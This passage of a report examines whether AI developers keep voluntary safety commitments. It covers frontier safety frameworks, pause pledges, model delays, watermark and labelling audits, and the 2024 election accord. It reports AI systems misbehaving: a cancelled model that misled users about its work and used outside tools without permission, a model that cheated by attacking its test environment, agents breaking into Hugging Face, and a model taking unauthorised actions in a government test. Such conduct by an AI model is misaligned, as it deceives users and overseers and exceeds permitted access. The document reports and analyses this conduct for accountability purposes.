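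The restriction was also temporary. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities*, notes that this was just over a week after the company filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Anthropic may have needed nine weeks to build the safeguards, or the listing may have made it keener to sell. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, a commentary in a business newsletter, accepts that the cautious roll-out was justified, but says somebody apparently got round Fable 5's safeguards shortly after the release. The US government's order of 12 June took both models offline soon afterwards.

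OpenAI's delay of its Astra model that summer is easier to connect with a written rule. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches it in either of two ways:

- by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help;
- by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

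On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had decided that Astra was over the threshold, the first of its models to reach it. Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model in stages, first to a limited set of organisations, and reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).

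OpenAI found that a model might be over a published threshold and cited the threshold as its reason for a delay. This counts as a changed decision, the fourth step on the ladder of outcomes. The delay lasted less than four weeks, though, and OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were good enough. It published some evidence for that judgement. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, so about one attempt in twelve still got through this layer of protection. OpenAI also gave both models near-impossible hacking tasks and the opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding computer system. The predecessor tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

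OpenAI was under other pressures in the same direction. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks afterwards. The company was also preparing for a stock-market listing, and several senior safety staff had left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI was also drafting a replacement for the rule while applying it. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

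In late September OpenAI went further and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and sometimes carried on without asking, even using outside tools when that could be risky. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of the same interview, says it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both counts. The cancelled model was more capable in other ways, writing better and giving up less readily on difficult tasks.

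The cancellation was a setback for OpenAI because it came the day before the company's annual developer conference, where it usually presents new products. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, two more models had come out the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and OpenAI hoped to build future models on the same base. A Senate subcommittee also held a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June. Jain spoke of a high bar for safety and alignment but, in these accounts, did not mention any threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

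OpenAI may also have held the model back for a simpler commercial reason, because customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work. Preventing accidents served the chemical companies' interests in a similar way.

### Two late documents

Google and xAI fell behind on the easiest step, publishing something.

In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on its new models' abilities, limits and safety tests. On 25 March 2025 it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without such a report. It published a short summary of the safety tests about three weeks later and a longer report after that. Google said it had tested the model and would publish the documents once the model left its experimental stage. But free users of the Gemini app could use the model within days of the launch, so the experimental label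 made little difference to who was exposed to any risk.

If Google did test the model first, it followed the procedure on time but was late with the paperwork, which is the reverse of symbolic adoption. Until the paperwork appeared, outsiders had to take Google's word that it had done the tests. Competition is the obvious explanation for the hurry, and Google wasn't the only company rushing. That April the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI staff felt they didn't have enough time to complete safety tests properly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

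xAI had promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft in time, but the draft covered only future models, and xAI undertook to issue a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May without any apparent public explanation, and published the finished framework in August.

The Seoul deadline probably explains the draft, since xAI had shown little interest in such documents before and produced one just as the summit opened. EU law explains the finished version at least as well as the pledge does. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and a few days earlier xAI had agreed to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which calls for a framework.

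### OpenAI's exception for risky rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, adding a clause that let it relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company argued that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and so limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. For example, if a rival's model already helps people make a weapon, blocking the same help in ChatGPT protects fewer people.

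OpenAI attached conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than most news coverage suggested, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met each of them, except for the announcement.

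The last condition also allows safeguards to decline slowly. Suppose a careless company sets its safeguards at 2 on a scale of 10, and OpenAI moves from 8 to 5. A third company with the same clause can then cite the careless one and move from 8 to 4. Both would still be more protective than the careless company. In the Astra case OpenAI tightened its safeguards instead, so the clause has mattered more for the precedent it sets than for its effect on OpenAI's practice.

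### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's change was larger. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, stated that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, has no such requirement.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but the thresholds were so ambiguous that the evidence persuaded few people. Governments had moved slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the think tank RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible"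 and will probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of complying. It rejected this, saying it would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. Few of its critics would have preferred that option.

Anthropic's central argument was that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do, while its previous policy had committed it to reducing its own models' risk whatever the others did. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In a statement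 reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Whether this argument holds depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. Suppose, in an invented example, that a careful developer adds 1 unit of risk a year and a careless rival adds 4. If the careful one pauses, the total falls from 5 to 4. The pause makes the public less safe only if the rival's risk then rises above 5, perhaps because it gains customers and staff and feels less pressure to match others' safeguards. That could happen, but Anthropic did not estimate the size of this effect. Every other developer, including the careless one, can make the same argument.

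The replacement for the commitment was more demanding in some ways. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In some circumstances, it must also submit the report to outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements. Anthropic also sets public goals and grades its own progress on them, but these are "not hard commitments". It separately lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

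A few conditional promises to delay remain. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those able to achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
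| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation, though it expected that situation when it rewrote the policy.

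The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Companies promised there to stop if a model's risks stayed above their thresholds, with no exception for what rivals might be doing. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds, which is true and a weakness of the text. Anthropic did keep a separate Seoul promise to explain publicly why it had changed its approach.

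A pause commitment, as a form of tied hands, burdens a company only if its safeguards fall behind while rivals are close. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before the promise was tested. Nobody can know whether it would have kept it. In Anthropic's defence, dropping a promise in advance and explaining why is more honest than breaking it in the middle of a race. But outsiders who had treated the pause commitment as evidence of Anthropic's caution now have to be more suspicious of every promise it could rewrite, including the new ones.

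### Moving goalposts and missing change logs

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had made theirs conditional on competitors' actions. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

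Companies argue that a framework written in 2023 was bound to need changing. OpenAI made this argument for its August rewrite, and it is reasonable, since a rule should change if it requires a company to test for the wrong danger or use a test that every model now passes. Stelling and colleagues agree that some revision is legitimate, but they object that several commitments became weaker or vaguer between versions without a clear justification. Without a *change log* (a dated list of edits with reasons), they argue, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or is backing down.

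They think the problem would shrink if companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept. If a developer had written in 2024 that it would tolerate a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a disaster and in 2026 changed the figure to one in a hundred thousand, readers could see that it now accepted ten times the risk. A company that uses words such as "acceptable" can make the same change without editing its document.

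Anthropic does better than the complaint implies. In its log, for example, it records that in March 2025 it stopped promising to define the tests for the next safety level before its models reached the current one, and explains why. But the entry for its biggest change, version 3.0, is only two sentences long and refers readers to a separate post. Anthropic's list of versions includes a marked-up comparison for each of the three revisions it made between April and May 2026, but not for version 3.0, so readers who want to check what was removed have to compare the two policies themselves. A marked-up comparison might have been unreadable, because version 3.0 was a complete rewrite.

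A change log doesn't prevent a company from weakening its policy. By May 2026 Anthropic had published eight versions of its policy in 32 months, four of them since February. Outsiders could follow most of the changes but couldn't stop any of them.

### Slowing down if everyone else does

After weakening their own pause commitments, the companies began calling for a collective pause. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all these calls were heavily conditional, requiring well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who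 would decide.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting although both would be better off cooperating. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, similarly wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of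 commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, Fortune (2026) reported in September.

Yet both companies slowed down on their own that summer. OpenAI's two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. Around the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Nolan adds that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without losing customers.

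Anthropic paused six months after it had dropped its promise to pause, so the promise can't explain the decision. The incidents probably explain it. The promise may still have had value, because the old policy could have required an open-ended halt, which would have been a much larger sacrifice than a few weeks without training some models. The two companies' pauses weaken the claim that no developer can slow down alone, since they show that a developer can do so for a few weeks.

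On 14 August, Anthropic maintained that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. The company's training pause, which followed incidents from late July and lasted several weeks, was probably in effect at the time. The statement and the pause are compatible if the pause covered only some models, but Anthropic disclosed the pause only afterwards.

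OpenAI now also requires staff to halt a training run or test if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a model's behaviour is a false alarm, according to Forlini (2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the pauses were "a good first step" and that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

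Adler's complaint also applies to the calls that followed. In a September essay, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI models' abilities but said this did not mean halting training. In November, Pachocki called for "common limits" across the industry, which companies would pass only once they understood how their models behaved. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) reproduces both passages. Reporter.gr notes that by late September Anthropic and OpenAI were also promising to limit the pace of their own internal development, a less conditional promise than any they made in the spring. Neither company stated its pace, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have kept this promise.

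### Which decisions a promise explains

| Case | Promise (and shared pledge) | What the company did | Its stated reason | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Report on each major model, 2023 (White House) | Published about three weeks after launch | The model was experimental | Competition to release quickly |
| OpenAI's new clause, April 2025 | Safeguards in its 2023 framework (Seoul) | Allowed itself to relax them if a rival releases a risky model | A rival's release would limit what its safeguards achieve | Competition |
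| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 rule, 2023 (Seoul, signed later) | Switched on stronger safeguards | Could not rule out help with weapons | Modest cost; narrower security standard |
| xAI's framework, May 2025 | Finished version within three months, February 2025 (Seoul) | Published it in August | None apparent | EU rules explain why it appeared when it did |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Pause commitment, 2023 (Seoul, signed later) | Dropped it | Pausing alone could make the public less safe | Competition; stock-market filing a few months later |
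| Mythos, April 2026 | No specific rule found (Seoul in general) | Restricted access to it | Hacking abilities | Publicity; time to build safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | "Critical" hacking threshold, 2023 (Seoul, signed later) | Delayed it by about four weeks | The model might be over the threshold | Hugging Face break-in; staff departures; coming listing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No specific rule found (Seoul in general) | Cancelled it | Less honest, and exceeded its permissions | Senate hearing; Florida lawsuit; a poor product |

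Written promises probably explain part of what happened with Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra. In both cases the company had published a threshold in its own framework before it built the model, cited that threshold when it acted, and did something it could otherwise have skipped. The shared pledges achieved less. The Seoul deadline probably led xAI to produce its draft, and the White House commitments may have led Google to publish its late summary sooner by giving critics grounds for complaint.

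The two companies backed away from promises that were open-ended and could have made them fall behind competitors. This roughly matches signalling theory, which predicts that competition should weaken pause commitments first. The same pattern would appear if companies had found that their earliest promises were badly designed, as Anthropic maintains, and eight cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

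These cases are also the ones that became public, most often because a company wanted credit or a journalist found a failure. A company that quietly tested a model for an extra month because of its framework would leave no public record, and neither would one that decided not to look too hard for a dangerous ability. For nearly all of the dozens of models released in this period, outsiders don't know whether a threshold came close to delaying the release, so they can't work out how often companies keep their promises when doing so is difficult.

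A known decision can be impossible to interpret without knowing the reason for it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had no plan to release "Model 2", an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos, although it was not slowing development broadly (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, suggests several good reasons for not releasing it. Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. Only withholding it because of the danger would count as keeping a safety promise.

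Unreleased models matter more as the gap between them and public ones grows. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. Some want future models kept for internal use, and others want training to stop. Several feared that executives would put profits before safety. The sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't report how many colleagues disagree with them, but they are in a position to see evidence that the companies don't publish.

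OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither company named a threshold at which it would slow down or hold back.

Most of what companies promised the White House concerned public releases, so a developer could satisfy those promises by keeping a model in-house. Only the developer could then use it. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside an OpenAI test, and some used a model OpenAI had not released.

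## Outside tests of products: content labels and the 2024 election accord

Outsiders can't examine a model that a company keeps in-house, but anyone can make an image with a public AI tool and check whether the file is marked as AI-made. Signatories of the White House commitments promised to develop ways of marking AI-made audio and images, and several social media companies have promised to label such content for their users. Researchers and journalists have tested both kinds of promise on the products themselves, so a company can't improve its results by rewriting a document.

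### How a file carries its origin

The most familiar mark is a visible label, such as a logo in the corner of a video or a note that a platform adds to a post. People can read these labels without special tools, but a user can crop out a logo, and a platform's note usually doesn't carry over when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere.

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that people can't see but software can detect. A company can add one by adjusting the pixels of a finished picture, or build it in from the start. Many image generators gradually turn random noise into a picture, so the company can put the pattern in the noise. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive an upload that discards everything else in the file. But only someone with the matching detector can find it, and companies often keep their detectors private.

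Companies can also watermark text, as Google's SynthID does by steering which words the model picks. OpenAI developed a text watermark, but as of late 2025 it was still looking for alternatives, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025). OpenAI worried that people would tamper with the watermark and that it would stigmatise non-native English speakers.

Signed metadata is stored alongside the picture, not in the picture itself. Metadata is information a file stores about itself, such as the date and camera model. In 2021 six organisations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began developing a common format for recording how a file was made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) now oversees the format, known as Content Credentials, and lists hundreds of members.

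According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the software that makes or edits a file writes a *manifest*, a set of statements about the file's origin, edits and any use of AI. The software ties the manifest to the file and signs it with a cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with a free online tool, and the check fails if somebody has since altered the file or the manifest. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that a manifest is evidence of a file's history but doesn't prove that its content is true. For example, a real photograph of a staged event could pass the check.

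People can remove the manifest without breaking its signature. A screenshot creates a new file without the manifest, and most platforms discard it during an upload, so a missing manifest is not evidence of whether a picture is real. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that platforms could deter removal only by treating files without credentials as suspicious, so real photographs would need credentials too. Most don't have them, since the first consumer camera to add them came out only in October 2023.

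A viewer sees a warning only if the generator adds a mark, the mark survives the upload, and the platform reads it and displays a label. Different companies often control the generator and the platform, so one can keep its promise while the viewer still sees no warning.

### Which image generators add marks

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 image generators found through Google, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face. They made at least two pictures with each, usually one of a PhD student and one fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the companies' documentation, inspected the files' metadata and ran every detector they could obtain.

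Only 19 of the 50 systems (38%) used any machine-readable mark. Twelve used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark; Google's Gemini used both. Nine put a visible mark on their images, and five of those let users remove it, in some cases by paying. The researchers may have missed undisclosed watermarks for which companies provided no detector, so the true share could be higher than 38%.

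Their results allow a rough comparison of signatories with other companies. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI had signed both the White House commitments and the 2024 election accord. All five marked the pictures made in their own apps, compared with 14 of the other 45 systems. But many of those 45 were small apps that ran somebody else's model. Among the ten systems whose owners had built their own model, all four belonging to these signatories used marks, as did four of the other six. This difference is too small to credit to the pledges. Two of Stability AI's models also produced unmarked pictures when the researchers ran them on Hugging Face.

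Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies mark pictures mainly because it serves their own interests. Many run social media platforms or search engines that they don't want filled with AI-made pictures, and models get worse when trained on AI output. Only two of the ten companies with their own models added visible marks, which customers tend to dislike. Companies seem to have been much more willing to add marks that customers wouldn't notice.

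### What happens after an upload

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, uploaded 516 posts with AI-made images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from theirs. A company should find content from its own tools the easiest to recognise, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse for those failures.

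That month *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight platforms, after confirming that the file carried Content Credentials. Its article *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to see and that didn't mention AI.

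One video is too few to estimate how often platforms apply labels, but it shows that all eight could lose the credentials. Not every missing label was a broken promise. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI-made video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and X had left the coalition after Elon Musk bought the company.

Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved. Some labelling still failed because companies used incompatible marks. Meta's generator recorded a picture's AI origin in an ordinary metadata field, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently weren't reading, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. Pinterest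 recognised OpenAI's credentials but not Google's. Meta didn't seem to add Content Credentials to its generator's output, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

The newest audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* (September 2026), covers more generators. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 files with ten tools, posted them from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours.

| Test | What the testers uploaded | Share that platforms labelled |
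|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| *Washington Post*, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | One of eight |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| *Drowning in AI Slop*, September 2026 | 17 files on four platforms, 59 uploads in all | 61% overall: Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

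The generators had put a machine-readable mark on 15 of the 17 files. Gemini's files were the only ones that every platform labelled. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it labelled neither of the OpenAI files, both of which had it. YouTube, which introduced its own detection system in May 2026, labelled a video that had only a visible logo.

The platforms still removed most metadata. When the researchers downloaded their posts, the marks that generally survived were the ones Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could find. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a new machine-readable mark to content it had labelled.

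All these audits used honestly posted files, which are the easiest to label. Someone who wants to deceive people can remove the metadata first or use a generator that never adds any. The September researchers therefore also examined 400 real posts, found by searching for terms such as "war", "storm" and "trump". They judged 43 to be deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated content that could pass as genuine. Only 14 of those (33%) had one of the platform's AI labels. They counted only clear cases, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

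Partial labelling may also do harm. Some of the earlier experiments they review found that people who get used to labels can become more inclined to believe misleading AI-made content without them. If so, a platform that labels honest users' pictures but misses deceptive ones could make the deception more effective.

Viewers still have limited help in checking whether content is AI-generated. In January 2026, Chomnalez and Marchl reported in *AI Fools Itself* that three leading chatbots, including OpenAI's own ChatGPT, failed to recognise Sora videos without visible watermarks in 78–95% of prompts. By August, new laws in California and the European Union had given companies a reason to offer detectors. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for them at thirteen companies. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, seven didn't appear to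 have a public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that caught every picture made with the company's own image generator.

### The Munich accord

The 2024 election accord was narrower, covering deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Twenty technology companies signed it at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. The conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* now lists 27, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, X and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs.

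The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that misrepresent the appearance, words or actions of candidates, election officials or other key figures, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. It exempts research demonstrations and products mainly for businesses.

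Signatories committed to eight steps "through 2024". They would develop technology to identify AI-made content, assess their models for election risks, and look for and respond to deceptive content on their platforms. They would also share methods with one another, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts and support public education.

Much of the accord's wording makes its commitments almost impossible to break. Companies committed to "working toward" attaching machine-readable marks "as appropriate" and to "seeking to detect" deceptive content. A company that worked toward marks all year but never attached any would have met the first commitment. The accord also set no common measures of progress and gave outsiders no right to check.

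A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, published *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), a review of what the signatories had reported. It draws on three opportunities the companies had to describe their progress. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, and 85% answered. Fewer than half contributed to a progress report on the accord's website. The Brennan Center wrote to all 27 that December, and 12 answered.

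The companies may have put more effort into answering Senator Warner than the Brennan Center because senators can write laws and hold hearings, which would fit the theory that voluntary measures are partly aimed at lawmakers. But Warner also asked first and in the middle of an election year, while the Brennan Center asked after the US vote, when interest had faded.

The Brennan Center rated each company on each of the eight commitments as met, partially met or not met, and kept the best rating from the three opportunities. It accepted everything the companies told it as true. Its ratings therefore measure how much a company reported, which is also a weakness of the White House scorecard. According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of the "not met" ratings were given because the company had sent no report, and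 the rest because its report left out that commitment.

A company's silence counts slightly more against it here than on the White House scorecard, because signatories had promised to be transparent with the public about their work on deceptive election content. Some companies that responded gave little detail. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe what they did. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry group as evidence that it was strengthening the industry's defences. Google was more specific, describing a €25 million contribution to media literacy and fact-checking.

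### Testing generators with election prompts

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried 40 prompts about the US presidential election on four image generators: Midjourney, OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of tests.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Stability AI had signed the accord. Midjourney, which had not, did worst, producing misleading pictures in 65% of its tests, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. If each tool received every prompt once, the signatories' tools must have produced misleading pictures in about 33% of their combined tests.

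The signatories' products were safer, but the accord can't explain much of the difference. Free Malaysia Today's *AI tools can generate misleading election images, claim researchers* (2024) reported the results on 6 March, less than three weeks after the signing, so the companies had hardly any time to change their products. The difference may well be another selection effect, and the results are more useful as a baseline.

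The tools were most likely to comply with requests for pictures of election fraud, such as ballots in the rubbish, and less likely to produce fake pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump. A picture of discarded ballots arguably falls outside the accord's definition of deceptive content, because it shows no candidate or official and doesn't mislead anyone about how to vote. A signatory could therefore have kept every promise in the accord without closing the largest gap in its safeguards.

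Midjourney had also separately promised to block images of Biden and Trump before the election. In a second round of tests for the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories II* (2024), researchers still got misleading pictures of the two men in 50% of attempts, because the block was easy to get round.

In May 2024 the group tested six voice-cloning tools. Researchers tried to make each tool read five false statements about elections in the voices of eight politicians, for a total of 240 attempts. They succeeded in 193 (80%), Newsday reported.

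ElevenLabs was the only one of the six companies that had signed the accord. According to NPR's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024), it blocked the cloning of some public figures' voices. Speechify had a policy against such cloning but no apparent means of enforcing it, and PlayHT had no such policy. ElevenLabs told NPR that it hoped competitors would introduce similar blocks and that it had more work to do itself.

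The Brennan Center (2025) rated six of the eight commitments as met after reading ElevenLabs' letter to Senator Warner about its safeguards. The voice test measured what someone with bad intentions could get from such tools, which illustrates why product tests are worth more than reports. But only one of the six companies had signed the accord, and there was no test from before it, so the voice test can't establish whether signing made ElevenLabs more careful.

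The tests also don't measure harm. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation changed the result of any major election in 2024. That could mean safeguards worked, few people tried to sway elections with AI, or fakes persuade fewer voters than expected.

### Pledge, law or customers

Product tests give good evidence of what a company's product does on a given day, but usually little evidence of why it does it. Labelling has improved since 2025, and several pressures on companies grew over the same period.

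Instagram's results changed the most, from 14% of Indicator's images labelled in March 2026 to 82% of the uploads in September, though differences in files and methods probably explain part of the jump. Meta had promised in February 2024 to label AI-made images, two years before Instagram's poor result. The EU's marking rules began to apply in August 2026, between the two tests. They mainly bind companies that make or use AI generators, but they also improve the marks in the files that platforms receive. EBU Spotlight (2026), from Europe's association of public broadcasters, notes that Meta, TikTok and others introduced detectors in the months around that date, and that the US midterm elections in November may also have influenced them.

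Comparing what a pledge covered with what it left out can help show whether it had an effect. As of October 2025, Meta had promised to use Content Credentials to label images but not video. In the September 2026 test, Instagram labelled eight of nine images and six of eight videos. If the pledge were driving the labels, the gap should have been wider. But the numbers are tiny, and once Meta had built a system for images, extending it to video may have taken little extra work. Meta may also have changed its promises between the two dates.

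Anthropic's case is clearer evidence that the law changed company practice. Anthropic had signed the White House commitments and the Munich accord, but neither required it to mark text. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no text watermark in Anthropic's products. Anthropic released a watermarking system in August 2026, the month the EU's rules took effect, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *We Can Now Track AI Generated Content* (2026) attributes the release to those rules.

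## The output of the Frontier Model Forum

An industry body mostly produces documents, grants and private exchanges between competitors, which are harder for outsiders to test than whether a platform labels a picture. The Frontier Model Forum is the leading developers' main industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the month they made their White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and those six were still the only members in June 2026. No Chinese developer is a member, nor are xAI, Mistral or Nvidia.

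### Members, money and rules

The Forum is a non-profit in the US tax category for trade associations, funded by its members' fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The 2025 figure is about $500,000 a member if all six paid equally. Programmes accounted for 61% of spending that year and administration for 35%.

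A board of company representatives oversees the Forum's director, Chris Meserole. At least four of the six board members listed in the annual report work in policy or external affairs, and none has a job title in safety research. They are well suited to negotiating an agreement between competitors, but they probably can't order changes to a model.

The founders had planned for more outside influence. In the Frontier Model Forum's 2023 announcement, *Our purpose*, they promised an advisory board within months. A 2024 copy of the Forum's *Our mission* page still included the promise, but the current page doesn't mention an advisory board.

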